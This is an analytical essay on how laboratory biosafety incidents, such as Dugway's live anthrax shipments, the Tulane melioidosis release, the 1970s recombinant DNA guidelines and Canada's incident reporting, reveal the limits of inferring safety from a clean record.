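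Melioidosis was then unknown in North America as a natural disease, so the laboratory was an obvious possible source. CDC's *Conclusion of Select Agent Inquiry into Burkholderia pseudomallei Release at Tulane* (2015) reported that the animals had the same strain as the laboratory and that the centre had failed to contain it. Investigators could not identify when transmission happened. Stobbe's *Louisiana germ release likely due to lax use of lab garments* (2015) reported that they thought staff had most likely carried the bacteria out on their clothes. Some workers did not fasten their protective outer garments properly, and they commonly walked to other areas in the scrubs and shoes they had worn underneath.

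Sources differ on how many animals caught it. Stobbe reports eight monkeys kept outside the laboratory, while the programme's report to Congress lists three primates. The two figures may be counts of different things, such as animals that fell ill and animals that only tested positive.

Tulane's laboratory was regulated, and the bacterium was in the programme's highest-risk tier of select agents. Epidemiologists generally define an outbreak as more cases than expected in a particular place and time. Two linked cases are enough where a disease does not normally occur, so the programme's claim is false by this definition.

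The programme could reply that it reserves the word "outbreak" for disease that spreads from animal to animal or reaches farms and wildlife. CDC found no evidence that the bacteria had reached the surrounding environment, and it considers the disease not to be transmissible between animals. The claim may be true in this narrower sense, but the programme would need to say which sense it means. Two smaller events need not count as outbreaks either, but they would have made a claim of no illness in animals false. In 2008 a cow tested positive for brucellosis in a healthy herd next to a research facility, which led to a $425,000 fine. In 2010 a release of classical swine fever virus made two animals ill.

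As at Texas A&M, inspectors found the serious problems at Tulane only after an infection was discovered. Tulane had worked with such agents since about 2008, and CDC officials said they had not previously detected a serious violation of this kind there. Investigators then documented the clothing problem on video.

### How much the claim supports

The claim is good evidence about deaths from select agents in registered laboratories. If about 9,000 people had approval in each of the 22 years from 2003 to 2024, that is roughly 200,000 person-years, and the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.5 deaths per 100,000 person-years. The true limit is somewhat higher because some approved people seldom handle the agents. If only half of them did so in a typical year, it would be 3 per 100,000. Deaths are also harder to miss than mild infections, although the Chicago doctors might not have connected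 their patient's death with his work if one of them had not learned what his job was.

The programme also gives readers more to check than most bodies that make such claims. Since 2016 it has published annual reports with counts of releases as well as illnesses. It carried out 196 inspections in 2024, and some of its inspections are unannounced. It suspended Tulane's select agent research in February 2015 and revoked one organisation's registration in 2023. It regulates some of the most dangerous work in biology, with agents such as Ebola virus and anthrax.

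The programme's counts of less serious events are weaker evidence. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2009) found that parts of the oversight depended on laboratories monitoring themselves and reporting their own incidents, as Texas A&M's failure to report had shown. The programme's information can also be incomplete. For GAO's *Inactivation of Pathogens*, it initially identified ten incidents from 2003 to 2015 in which laboratories had failed to kill select agents completely. GAO found eleven more, which the programme then confirmed.

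The claim is almost no evidence about laboratories that work only with pathogens outside the programme. In 2007 no federal agency was counting all the country's laboratories at biosafety levels 3 and 4, and GAO found in 2009 that none was responsible for doing so. There is little sign that this has changed. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024) lists 187 organisations with level 3 laboratories and eight with level 4, but includes only those registered with the programme in 2022. It also notes that, outside the programme, no federal law on laboratory biosafety carries enforceable penalties, and that federal policies generally do not cover privately funded research.

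Many infections come from pathogens that the programme does not regulate. The Federal Select Agent Program's current *Select Agents and Toxins List* includes neither *Salmonella* nor *Brucella*, which caused most of the published infections that Willemarck and colleagues reviewed.

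## Live anthrax sent out as dead, found in 2015

The select agent rules don't apply to dead pathogens, so a laboratory that has killed a batch of anthrax bacteria can send samples to places that have never registered with the programme. According to GAO, the US Army's Dugway Proving Ground, a test site in Utah, made 575 shipments from 2004 to 2015 of anthrax that it believed was dead but that contained live bacteria. No one is known to have fallen ill, and the shipments continued for years despite a warning in 2007.

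Inactivation means making a pathogen unable to cause disease while keeping the features that researchers need. Anthrax bacteria can form spores, which are dormant cells with tough shells. Developers of anthrax detectors want dead spores with intact shells, because the detectors have to recognise them. Heat kills pathogens cheaply but can destroy their proteins. Dugway used gamma radiation, which damages DNA and leaves proteins largely unharmed. Spores are hard to kill, and having to keep them intact makes it harder to build in a safety margin.

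### How a sterility test can miss a survivor

After inactivating a batch, a laboratory can check for live anthrax by trying to grow bacteria from part of it. The test uses up the material, so testing the whole batch would leave nothing to send out. Dugway tested 5 per cent of each batch, the smallest share at any of the four Defense Department laboratories that inactivated anthrax, according to CIDRAP's *Poor inactivation, testing blamed for DoD anthrax errors*.

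Suppose that a single spore survives in a well-mixed batch, and that any live spore in the tested portion will grow. The survivor is equally likely to be anywhere in the batch, so the chance that it is in the tested 5 per cent is 5 per cent. The test will therefore miss it 95 times in 100. If there are *k* survivors and the laboratory tests a share *s* of the batch, the test misses them only when all *k* are in the untested part:

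chance of missing them = (1 − s)^k.

GAO found that laboratories tested anywhere from 1 to 50 per cent of a sample.

| Share tested | Chance of missing 1 survivor | Chance of missing 10 survivors | Survivors needed for a 95% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 90% | 299 |
| 5% | 95% | 60% | 59 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.1% | 5 |

If a test of 5 per cent of a batch finds no live spores, that is good evidence, by the rule of three, that fewer than about 60 survived in the whole batch, but poor evidence that none did.

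Testing a larger share could still miss live spores, because radiation can injure spores without killing them, and injured spores may start to grow only after the test has ended. According to CIDRAP, the Defense Department's review also found that Dugway began its tests very soon after irradiation.

### The package without a certificate

Dugway issued a "death certificate" for each batch that passed its test. In spring 2015 it sent a sample without one to a company in Maryland. Christian Hassell, a Defense Department official, told Congress that July that the shipment was part of a blind trial to see whether recipients could detect the material (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, *Continuing Concerns with the Federal Select Agent Program*, 2016). Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work said at a briefing covered by BuzzFeed News that the company checked for live spores only because the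 certificate was missing. The company found live spores and told CDC on 22 May.

Dugway had produced 86 batches since 2004 and still had 33 of them. According to the U.S. Army's *AR 15-6 Investigation Report* (2015), a new CDC test found live spores in 17 of the 33. Over 12 years, samples from those 17 batches had reached 194 laboratories in all 50 states and nine foreign countries. The Defense Department's review, published in July 2015, had counted only the 86 laboratories that Dugway supplied directly. Many of the others had received their samples from one of those 86. None of the 63 batches available to test at the department's other three laboratories contained live spores.

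The true number of recipients is probably higher than 194, because nobody could test the 53 Dugway batches that were no longer in stock. If live spores were as common in those as in the tested batches, about 27 more batches were live, and the count of 194 leaves out any laboratory that received samples only from those 27.

The Army's investigators could not tell whether the original tests had missed live spores or whether damaged spores had repaired themselves in storage. Either way, samples certified as dead contained live spores when someone later checked them.

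### Warnings that Dugway treated as routine

Dugway's staff had often seen inactivation fail. When a test showed growth, they irradiated the batch again and retested it until it passed. Dugway officials first told investigators that spores survived irradiation 2 to 3 per cent of the time, but BuzzFeed News reports that investigators put the figure at 21 per cent. Daniel Sosin of CDC told Congress that these failures should have shown that the method's safety margin was too small. Staff noticed each failure but did not recognise it as an incident.

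A simple calculation shows how serious that figure was. Suppose that the 21 per cent came from tests on 5 per cent of each batch, and that survivors occurred at random at the same average rate in every batch. That average would then be about 4.7 survivors per batch, since

1 − e^(−0.05 × 4.7) ≈ 0.21,

and about 99 per cent of the batches that passed would still have contained at least one. Real batches vary, and if a few had thousands of survivors and most had none, far fewer of the passing batches would have been live. But with so small a sample, the failures that staff saw could have been a small part of the total.

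An outside warning had also come in April 2007, when a research facility tested a Dugway shipment certified as dead and found live anthrax. The health department's inspector general concluded that Dugway had ignored its own test showing growth. The inspector general sent a notice of violation but did not fine Dugway, reasoning that fining a federal laboratory only moves public money around.

The Defense Department's review found no single root cause. According to Inside Defense, a defence news service, it concluded that staff appeared to have followed their protocols, but that the protocols were inadequate on radiation dose, testing and preventing contamination. CIDRAP quotes the review as saying that the key issue was the test's failure to detect live spores, rather than the failure of irradiation. The review also attributed the problem partly to limited scientific knowledge about how to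 kill spores and confirm that they are dead.

Outside scientists disputed this. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, told BuzzFeed News that the review was "pretty much" a whitewash because it blamed procedures rather than people. Ernest Blatchley of Purdue University said that research on killing anthrax spores was quite extensive.

The Army's own investigation, completed that December, partly supported the critics. It found that a culture of complacency had existed since at least 2008, that some staff had manipulated or carelessly prepared critical documents, including death certificates for the spores, and that managers had played down mishaps in reports to their superiors. Investigators also found contamination outside the sealed equipment in one laboratory, so some live spores may have entered the samples after irradiation. They could not show that any one person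 or failure had caused the shipments.

Inspections had missed all this. Inspectors came every two or three years and reviewed written procedures and the state of the building, but not how Dugway made its batches. Laboratories also tended to cut back their select agent work before announced visits, so inspectors saw less of it.

### Three discoveries in the summer of 2014

CDC had made a similar mistake a year earlier. In June 2014 its researchers treated anthrax bacteria with a chemical and moved samples to a laboratory with a lower biosafety level, where colleagues were testing equipment for identifying pathogens. GAO reports that up to 70 staff were potentially exposed. The researchers had checked culture dishes for growth after 24 hours, which was too soon, and seen none. CDC (2014) reports that a scientist noticed bacteria growing on the dishes about a week later, when they were still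 in the incubator. If staff had thrown the dishes away after the first check, they would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

The investigation that followed concerned CDC's own laboratories. Hassell told Congress that the Defense Department did not ask its laboratories to check their methods in response. Dugway kept sending out live anthrax for almost another year.

In the second case, a CDC influenza laboratory contaminated a sample of a fairly mild bird flu virus with the much more dangerous H5N1 strain and sent it to a Department of Agriculture poultry laboratory. Researchers there became suspicious when their chickens died unexpectedly, and they told the CDC laboratory in late May 2014. About six weeks later, on 11 July, CDC's director, Tom Frieden, said that the agency's leadership had learned of the accident only that week, according to a transcript in ISHN, a workplace safety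 magazine. GAO found in 2016 that some other federal agencies also did not routinely report laboratory incidents to senior officials.

The third discovery came on 1 July 2014 at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US agency for medical research. Staff of the Food and Drug Administration, which had laboratories on the campus, were clearing out a cold-storage room before a move when they found a box of old vials, some labelled as smallpox. CDC later grew live virus from two of them. Under an international agreement, only two laboratories in the world were supposed to hold smallpox virus, and neither was at NIH. The vials were not on any official inventory, so an inspector who checked every listed vial would have found nothing wrong.

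As at Dugway, neither human illness nor routine inspection revealed any of these failures. Each could have gone undiscovered for longer if the incubator had been cleaned promptly, the flock had been hardier or the move had been cancelled.

### Why no harm did not mean no failure

A safeguard can fail without causing harm if the dose is low, if something else protects people or if they are lucky. All three may have helped at Dugway. Marcia Crosse of GAO told Congress, "We've been lucky so far." Work said the samples were small amounts of liquid with extremely low concentrations of spores, according to U.S. Forces Korea's *Work Vows DoD's Live Anthrax Incident 'Will Never Happen Again'* (2015). Spores in liquid are less likely than dry powder to become airborne and be inhaled, which causes the deadliest form of anthrax. The recipients also worked with the samples in laboratories, and 31 people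 took preventive treatment after the discovery.

The absence of infections said little about whether inactivation worked. Let *f* be the chance that a shipment is live and *c* the chance that a live shipment infects someone. The chance that any given shipment causes an infection is then

f × c.

A record of no infections sets an upper limit only on this product. If *c* is small enough, workers will probably stay well whether *f* is zero or one. With 575 live shipments and no known infections, the rule of three gives an upper limit for *c* of about 0.5 per cent, though the true limit is higher because shipments from the same batch are not independent. That is fairly reassuring about low-dose anthrax in liquid. But no one could calculate this limit until they knew the shipments were live, and before then the lack of infections seemed to be evidence that inactivation worked.

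Someone might also have had an infection that nobody recognised. Michael Burgess, a congressman and doctor, pointed out at the hearing that early anthrax looks like an ordinary viral illness. A laboratory worker who believed the spores were dead would have had no reason to mention them to a doctor.

GAO describes a university laboratory that used its clean record to justify skipping the test. The laboratory used heat to kill *Burkholderia pseudomallei*, the bacterium that infected the monkeys at Tulane. Staff did not notice that the heating block had not reached the right temperature, and live samples left containment untested. University officials said staff had done the procedure "thousands of times" and that past samples had always been dead. Those results showed that the procedure worked when the heating block did, but without a test staff could not tell when the block had stopped working.

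### Were the other safeguards a success?

Laboratories use several layers of protection because any one of them can fail. If one fails and nobody is hurt, the system has arguably worked as designed. The Army's investigators took roughly this view, crediting "significant safeguards" with ensuring that the shipments were not a threat. In *Relax about the Anthrax*, a commentary for the security website War on the Rocks, Mauroni (2015) urged similar calm.

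They have a point, since a system that harms people whenever one part breaks is worse than one that does not. But the remaining protection is weaker, and a record of no infections is unlikely to reveal the difference. Suppose that three independent layers each fail once in 100 shipments, and that someone is infected only if all three fail. The risk is then one in a million per shipment. If one layer stops working, the risk rises a hundredfold, to one in 10,000. Over 575 shipments, the chance that nobody is infected is about 99.94 per cent with all three layers and 94.4 per cent with two.

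The safety layers at Dugway were also not independent. Recipients could work without the precautions for live anthrax because they believed the spores were dead. According to BuzzFeed News, defence officials said the recipients were not the much rarer laboratories that regularly handle live anthrax. So when inactivation failed, the people exposed had less protection than they would have had if they had known the spores were live. The low concentration of spores did protect them, but Dugway had not planned it as a safeguard.

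Failed inactivation can do far more harm when the pathogen is contagious. The Beijing SARS outbreak of 2004, which probably began this way, killed an infected researcher's mother. Good precautions elsewhere in a laboratory offer little protection if staff take live virus out of containment believing it is dead.

The objection is more persuasive against a rule that requires perfection. The Army's investigators noted that only a test that used up the whole batch could guarantee that no spores were alive, and they recommended that regulators consider exempting amounts too small to infect anyone. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Guidance on the Inactivation or Removal of Select Agents and Toxins* now acknowledges that testing may be too limited to demonstrate full sterility, and expects laboratories to determine the risk that live material remains. Hassell told Congress that the Defense Department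 was considering whether to stop using death certificates because they might send the wrong message.

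## Recombinant DNA after 1975: a clean record supported by experiments

Dugway's clean record was misleading because nobody had measured how often its shipments were live. Scientists who began moving genes between species in the 1970s also had a clean record, but they tested some of the dangers directly. Fredrickson, a former director of NIH, notes in his history *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991) that none of the hazards they had feared appeared in the following 15 years or so.

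### What scientists feared

Recombinant DNA is DNA that researchers have joined from different sources. To copy a gene, they insert it into a vector, such as a plasmid (a small ring of bacterial DNA), which carries it into a bacterium. The bacterium then copies the gene each time it divides. Most researchers used *Escherichia coli*, a species that lives in the human gut.

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was planning to join DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, to DNA from a virus that infects bacteria. His student Janet Mertz wanted to see whether *E. coli* would copy the combined DNA. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, telephoned Berg to object that the bacteria could grow in people's intestines. Berg postponed putting the DNA into *E. coli*. In 1973, other researchers joined two plasmids and put them into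 *E. coli* using a method that many laboratories could use.

Fredrickson quotes a working group that described three possible dangers. A transplanted gene might make the bacterium produce a poison. It might make the bacterium more virulent or able to live in new places. Or the DNA might get out of the bacterium, infect an animal or plant and alter its cells. Nobody had seen any of these happen. The biologist Sydney Brenner warned that in this field, unlike driving, "accidents are self-replicating and could also be contagious" (Cobb, 2025, *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*).

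### From a voluntary pause to federal guidelines

In July 1974 a committee led by Berg asked scientists everywhere to put off experiments that gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that inserted DNA from animal viruses. According to Cook-Deegan, in *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a 1997 paper for a US bioethics commission, nobody is known to have broken the pause. This is weak evidence that everyone kept to it, because the pause was voluntary and had no inspectors. But scientists had little to gain by cheating, since publishing the results would have exposed them.

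About 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed to resume recombinant DNA work with safeguards. Only four or five voted against the final statement. The safeguards included physical containment, such as sealed cabinets, and biological containment, the use of bacteria and vectors too weak to survive outside the laboratory. An NIH committee immediately adopted the statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories, and NIH issued full guidelines in June 1976. These prohibited some experiments and set containment levels for others.

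The guidelines were binding on scientists funded by NIH, but not on private companies. Drug companies said they followed them voluntarily, according to a trade magazine article kept with Fornell's *Letter from G. Willard Fornell to Norman J. Letker* (1977). The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, temporarily banned the research. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills to regulate it, but none became law, so NIH had no authority to find out what happened in a company's laboratory and could learn little from the absence of reported accidents there.

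### Testing the bacteria

By 1978 American researchers had carried out more than 250 studies with recombinant DNA. Even if any harm would have been recorded and none had occurred, the rule of three would allow a risk of up to 1.2 per cent per study, which is far too high for an accident that might start an epidemic. The case for looser rules needed other evidence, and much of it came from experiments on the bacteria themselves.

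Most researchers used K-12, a strain taken from a hospital patient in the 1920s and grown in laboratories ever since. Two British bacteriologists, Ephraim Anderson and H. Williams Smith, gave it to human volunteers and found that it disappeared from their faeces within days. At Asilomar they presented evidence that it was also unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria.

Such tests are much more informative than noting that a volunteer stayed well. Cobb writes that one scientist said in 1975 that he had swallowed his engineered microbe without ill effects. A single healthy volunteer is compatible, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, with a risk of illness as high as 95 per cent. Measuring how quickly the bacteria disappear tests whether they persist, which they would have to do before they could cause most of the feared harms.

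Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama weakened K-12 further to make a strain called χ1776. It needs a cell-wall ingredient that is scarce in the gut, and bile kills it. For the second of three grades of biological containment, NIH required that no more than one bacterium in 100 million could preserve the inserted DNA under conditions like those outside the laboratory. Even under this demanding standard, a spill of ten billion bacteria could leave 100 survivors.

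Wells, Johnson and Kan (1978), in *Inability of debilitated Escherichia coli χ1776 to colonise germ-free rodents*, found that the strain failed to colonise animals with no gut bacteria. These animals should have been unusually easy to colonise, because an introduced strain normally has to compete with resident bacteria.

### The polyoma experiments

A bacterium that cannot settle in the gut might still release a dangerous gene while passing through. In the late 1970s Malcolm Martin, Wallace Rowe and their colleagues at NIH tested this possibility with polyoma, a virus that can cause tumours in rodents. Polyoma was a good choice because it infects mice very easily and is not known to harm people. The team worked in a maximum-containment laboratory at Fort Detrick.

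The researchers inserted the virus's complete DNA into a plasmid and put the plasmid into χ1776. Then they fed the live bacteria to some mice and injected them into others. None of the mice became infected with the virus. Purified plasmids carrying one copy of the viral DNA did not infect mice either. But when the researchers used an enzyme to cut the viral DNA out of the plasmid, it did infect mice. This showed that the DNA was intact and that the test could detect an infection, which made the negative results credible.

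An experiment like this can set a much lower limit on risk than years of ordinary work, because researchers can choose the dose. Suppose, with invented figures, that 30 mice each receive a billion bacteria and none becomes infected. If each bacterium has the same small, independent chance *p* of causing an infection, the upper limit is

p ≈ 3 / (30 × 1,000,000,000) = 1 in 10 billion.

If people were no more susceptible than mice, someone who accidentally swallowed a million of the bacteria would have at most a one in 10,000 chance of infection. The calculation applies only to that gene, vector and strain, but it doesn't depend on a worker noticing or reporting an accident.

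The team did infect some mice by injecting them with a bacterial virus that carried two copies of the polyoma DNA joined end to end. A mouse cell can cut one complete copy out of such a pair. The feared route of infection was therefore possible, at least by injection, though polyoma virus itself was far more infectious.

Critics argued that researchers had chosen their tests partly to reassure the public. The environmental news site Grist summarises the case made by the historian Susan Wright, whose book *Molecular Politics* examines how the dispute over hazards ended. In a transcript of a planning meeting, one participant said that using known pathogens would make more scientific sense but would take them "politically in the wrong direction", and another called the matter "molecular politics, not molecular biology".

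Grist also reports that weakened bacteria caused tumours in some test animals and that no major journal published the disturbing results. The second claim is at least partly wrong, because *Science* published the team's tumour tests in hamsters in September 1979. The criticism of the team's choice of tests is stronger, because the polyoma work addressed the fear that viral DNA would escape from a bacterium but could not show what would happen if someone put a toxin gene into a bacterium that thrives in the gut. If, as Grist reports, NIH told a 1979 press conference that "this form of research is perfectly safe", it went well beyond the evidence.

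### Why NIH loosened the rules

Experts who met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977 concluded that K-12 was very unlikely to become a dangerous gut pathogen. Biologists found that bacteria exchange genes in nature, so some of the feared combinations might not be new. They also found that animal genes often contain stretches that bacteria cannot remove, which makes it harder for a bacterium to produce an animal protein by accident.

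NIH substantially relaxed its recombinant DNA guidelines in December 1978 and then revised them about every three months. In September 1979 its advisory committee voted to exempt much of the work with E. coli K-12. Some scientists objected that the new results were less clear than supporters claimed and that questions raised at the Falmouth meeting remained unanswered.

The evidence was strongest for K-12 and its weakened descendants, and NIH loosened the rules most for those strains. But scientific findings were not the only influence. Cook-Deegan notes that researchers lobbied hard against legislation and that early successes in copying useful genes drew attention to the benefits. The experiments justified some relaxation, but they don't show that each change came at the right time.

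### The uncertified vector in San Francisco

The guidelines could protect people only if scientists followed them. In January 1977, NIH's advisory committee provisionally approved pBR322, a new plasmid made at the University of California, San Francisco. Researchers were not allowed to use it until the NIH director certified it. Axel Ullrich, a researcher at the university, heard of the approval by telephone and began using the plasmid to copy the rat insulin gene. Peter Seeburg, another researcher there, used it to copy the gene for rat growth hormone. Ullrich later said he had not known that approval and certification were different.

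Cook-Deegan's account, which reprints findings from a later patent trial, shows how long the breach stayed off the official record.

| Date in 1977 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 4 February | Ullrich and colleagues learn that pBR322 is not certified |
| By 19 March | William Rutter, the department head, tells NIH's deputy director for science by telephone |
| 19 March | Ullrich destroys the bacteria, by the university's account |
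| 23 May | The university announces the insulin result without mentioning the breach |
| May–June | The chairman of the university's biosafety committee hears rumours, and the committee gets an incomplete account |
| 9 September | A reporter's call alerts the NIH office that oversees the guidelines |
| 30 September | *Science* publishes the story |

Rutter testified that he had kept the call informal to pass on news of the breach without creating a need for formal disclosure. A senior NIH official therefore knew about the breach almost six months before the responsible office did. That office had very few staff and usually kept no records of telephone calls.

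The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) reported that the researchers said they had destroyed the material as soon as they realised their mistake. In fact they kept the bacteria for six weeks after the February meeting. The trial judge found in 1995 that they had knowingly continued the work, kept DNA from it, and published data from the uncertified plasmid as if from a certified one. The judge ruled that the university could not enforce its patent because it had misled the patent office. In 1997 an appeals court reversed that ruling because the choice of plasmid would not have affected the patent office's decision. It agreed with the judge, however, that the disputed patent claims were invalid because the patent did not adequately describe the invention. The court also wrote that pBR322 appeared to have been used.

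The breach endangered nobody, as far as anyone knows. Tests completed that May suggested that pBR322 in weakened bacteria was among the safest combinations available, and NIH certified it in July. Cook-Deegan points out that the forbidden experiments were technically safer than the permitted ones that replaced them.

The timing of the disclosure still mattered because Congress was debating regulation that spring, and Cook-Deegan thinks news of the breach might have led to a stricter law. The main argument against such a law was arguably that scientists seemed able to regulate themselves. Anyone who cited a lack of violations in June 1977 would have been relying on a record that was clean only because the people who knew about the breach had not formally reported it.

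Cook-Deegan counts one other known violation. In 1980 Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, put recombinant DNA into two patients abroad without the required approval. NIH made enquiries after hearing rumours, and the *Los Angeles Times* made the story public. Outside scrutiny also produced a false alarm when an environmental group found that NIH lacked a required document for a Harvard laboratory. Investigators concluded that the laboratory had worked safely and within the guidelines.

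### Effective safeguards or a small hazard?

One reading of this history is that self-regulation worked. Scientists warned of the risks before anyone was hurt, stopped the experiments that worried them most, resumed under strict rules and relaxed those rules as they learned more. The other reading is that the hazard was small from the start. If so, breaking the rules would have done no more harm than following them, and the safeguards never faced a serious test.

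Both readings predict a clean record under strict rules. They differ on what should happen when a safeguard is missing.

| Evidence | If the safeguards prevented serious harm | If the hazard was small | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rules, 1976–78 | No harm | No harm | No known harm |
| Animals deliberately exposed | Illness or infection | Neither | No infection from live χ1776, but some from injected double copies |
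| Rules relaxed | More harm | No change | No known increase |
| Rules broken | Harm in some cases | No harm | No known harm, but few cases |

The third row is useful because the same laboratories continued with fewer precautions. The evidence would be stronger if someone had monitored their staff equally closely before and after the change. The San Francisco breach adds little evidence because the researchers broke the rule with an unusually safe plasmid.

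The evidence suggests that work with K-12 posed a small hazard. The hazard was small partly because researchers had safeguards in their choice of K-12, a strain that did not live in people, and of vectors that did not spread between bacteria. Scientists who had supported the 1974 pause later explained that they had imagined researchers using many strains of *E. coli*, some able to live in people, with vectors that could spread.

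To separate the two effects, researchers would have had to put the same genes into K-12 and into a strain that thrives in the gut, then give both to animals under strict containment. If only the second strain had caused illness, that would have shown that the choice of K-12 prevented harm, whereas no illness from either would have shown that the genes posed little danger in both. This experiment resembles the test with known pathogens that some planners had thought politically unwise.

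Laboratories could have tested physical containment separately by regularly checking their workers' faeces for marked laboratory strains. If a sensitive test never found any, the cabinets and procedures were probably keeping the bacteria in. If it often found them in healthy workers, containment was leaking but the bacteria were harmless. Without such data, the clean record gives little reason to credit the physical precautions.

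Fredrickson argues that the later absence of harm should play no part in judging Asilomar, because the participants could not have known about it. He is right that it has no bearing on whether their caution was reasonable, just as buying fire insurance can be sensible even if the house never burns down. But by the same reasoning, defenders of self-regulation cannot cite the clean record as proof that it worked.

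### What speakers made of the precedent in 2025

About 300 people met at Asilomar in February 2025 for the fiftieth anniversary of the 1975 meeting. A speaker quoted by Michigan Public (2025) said that the original meeting had become a "mythical sort of event" that people invoked in many different ways. AI was one of the main themes, mostly as a tool for biotechnology. Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* describes 27 statements from the anniversary meeting. According to Cobb, who took part, the most detailed one accepted that AI could transform biotechnology and proposed ways to assess its risks and prevent misuse worldwide. A statement could be published with the support of only about 30 participants, so the statements did not represent a consensus like that of 1975.

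Cobb doubted that the precedent could still help with AI in general. He argued that people must debate a technology before it is commercialized, and that large financial interests had already made AI very hard to restrain. He thought little could be done until AI's harms became overwhelming.

The history of recombinant DNA only partly fits this contrast. Cobb reports that a few weeks before the 1975 meeting, Berg learned that Stanford and the San Francisco campus had secretly sought a patent on a key technique. The historian Yi (2025) finds that by the late 1970s, disputes over patents and competition increasingly overshadowed concern about safety. The judge in the insulin case also concluded that commercial interests had driven the continued use of data from the uncertified plasmid. Money was already involved when scientists were writing and testing the rules, though on a far smaller scale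 than in AI today.

*Taking responsibility*, an article written for the anniversary, challenges the use of Asilomar as a model. It argues that letting scientists govern themselves may win public acceptance and protect their independence for a while, but eventually creates distrust. This conflicts with the more hopeful view that experts can show responsibility by writing their own rules. The San Francisco episode supports this criticism because the public learned of the breach from a journalist and the researchers' account left out important facts.

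An earlier case study from an AI safety institute, *The Asilomar Conference*, examines how concrete the problem was in the 1970s and how easily scientists could delay their work. The scientists had advantages on both points, because they could name particular experiments to avoid and test a feared outcome in mice, and most relied on public funders who could withhold grants. AI developers that make voluntary safety commitments are more like the drug companies in 1977, which said they followed the guidelines although NIH had no power to check.

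## Canada's compulsory reporting, and what makes people report

In 1977 NIH could not make drug companies report accidents with recombinant DNA. Canada has since given a regulator the power to require incident reports for most laboratory work with human pathogens, including work done by companies. Since December 2015, licensed laboratories have had to report incidents to the Public Health Agency of Canada, which publishes yearly totals alongside the number of licences. The figures include a lot of routine work that those of the US select agent programme leave out, but they still depend on someone noticing an incident and reporting it.

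### What laboratories must report

Canada sorts pathogens into four risk groups. Work with groups 2 to 4 needs a licence, but work with group 1, such as harmless strains of *E. coli*, does not (Nafees, Gauthier and colleagues, 2025, *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2023*). About 93 per cent of licences are for group 2, which includes *Salmonella*.

A licensed facility must report every exposure incident without delay. It must also report when a pathogen goes missing, when it releases one by accident, or when it finds one it has no licence for. The Government of Canada requires everyone who works under a licence to tell the licence holder and the biological safety officer about such events. The facility then fills in an online form, which the agency's staff check. In 2024 they received 102 exposure reports and ruled out 31, for instance because nobody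 had been exposed or the law did not cover the event.

After each exposure report, the facility must send a follow-up report on the incident's underlying causes and what it has done about them. Facilities blamed human factors, such as a lapse of concentration or a skipped step, for 62 per cent of the incidents in 2024, and missing, unsuitable or ignored procedures for 38 per cent, though one incident can have several causes. In 2023, facilities changed their procedures after 83 per cent of the incidents they attributed to procedures, but dealt with the equipment after only half of those they attributed to equipment.

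The law does not require facilities to report exposures to blood, urine or other samples that nobody has cultured or processed. The compulsory count therefore omits an infection that a technician catches from a patient's blood, though it would include the same infection caught from bacteria grown from that blood. While Parliament was considering the law, a committee heard a proposal to limit reportable releases to those "from the facility", because some laboratories worried about having to report simple spills, according to openparliament.ca.

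Under the Government of Canada's *Human Pathogens and Toxins Act* (2015), a licence holder had to report an incident when there was "reason to believe" that it had caused disease or might have done so. Since 26 March 2026, the current version of the Act (2026) has required a report when there are "reasonable grounds to suspect" this. If laboratories treat suspicion as a lower threshold than belief, they may report more incidents in 2026 even if they have no more accidents.

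### Incidents and people

The agency confirmed 361 exposure incidents from 2016 to 2022, affecting 781 people (Balbontin, Gauthier and colleagues, 2024, *Canadian laboratory incidents with human pathogens and toxins*). Ten of the incidents involved a confirmed infection and 15 a suspected one. *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2024* (Tran, Gauthier and colleagues, 2025) reports 71 incidents affecting 132 people in 2024.

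The number of incidents and the number of people affected can change at different rates. Between 2023 and 2024, incidents rose by 13 per cent, from 63 to 71, while the number of people affected rose by 55 per cent, from 85 to 132, mainly because there were more incidents that each exposed over five people. If a technician opens a plate of *Brucella* on a bench in a crowded room, that counts as one incident, however many colleagues are nearby.

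| Year | Active licences | Exposure incidents | Incidents per 1,000 licences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 835 | 43 | 51.5 |
| 2017 | 905 | 42 | 46.4 |
| 2018 | 985 | 93 | 94.4 |
| 2019 | 996 | 61 | 61.2 |
| 2020 | 999 | 39 | 39.0 |
| 2021 | 1,027 | 44 | 42.8 |
| 2022 | 1,048 | 39 | 37.2 |
| 2023 | 1,057 | 63 | 59.6 |
| 2024 | 1,052 | 71 | 67.5 |

These totals can grow years later, because every facility must keep an internal record of its incidents and inspectors compare that record with what the facility has reported. Nafees and colleagues mention one inspection that uncovered unreported exposure incidents from as far back as 2016. The agency says it does not know how much under-reporting remains.

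Comparing records cannot reveal exposures that nobody noticed. *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021* (El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues, 2022) describes nine confirmed infections among 668 exposed people, or 1.3 per cent. In five of the nine cases, nobody recognised the exposure until the worker fell ill. All five were gut infections, four with *Salmonella* and one with *E. coli*. Excluding them leaves four infections among about 663 people, or 0.6 per cent, and in those four cases someone had noticed the exposure. Workers may have had many more unnoticed exposures that did not make them ill, and a reporting law cannot reveal those.

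### Did accidents double in 2018?

Reported exposure incidents rose from 42 in 2017 to 93 in 2018, while the number of licences grew by only 9 per cent. An increase this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. Balbontin and colleagues could not tell whether laboratories had more accidents or reported a larger share of them.

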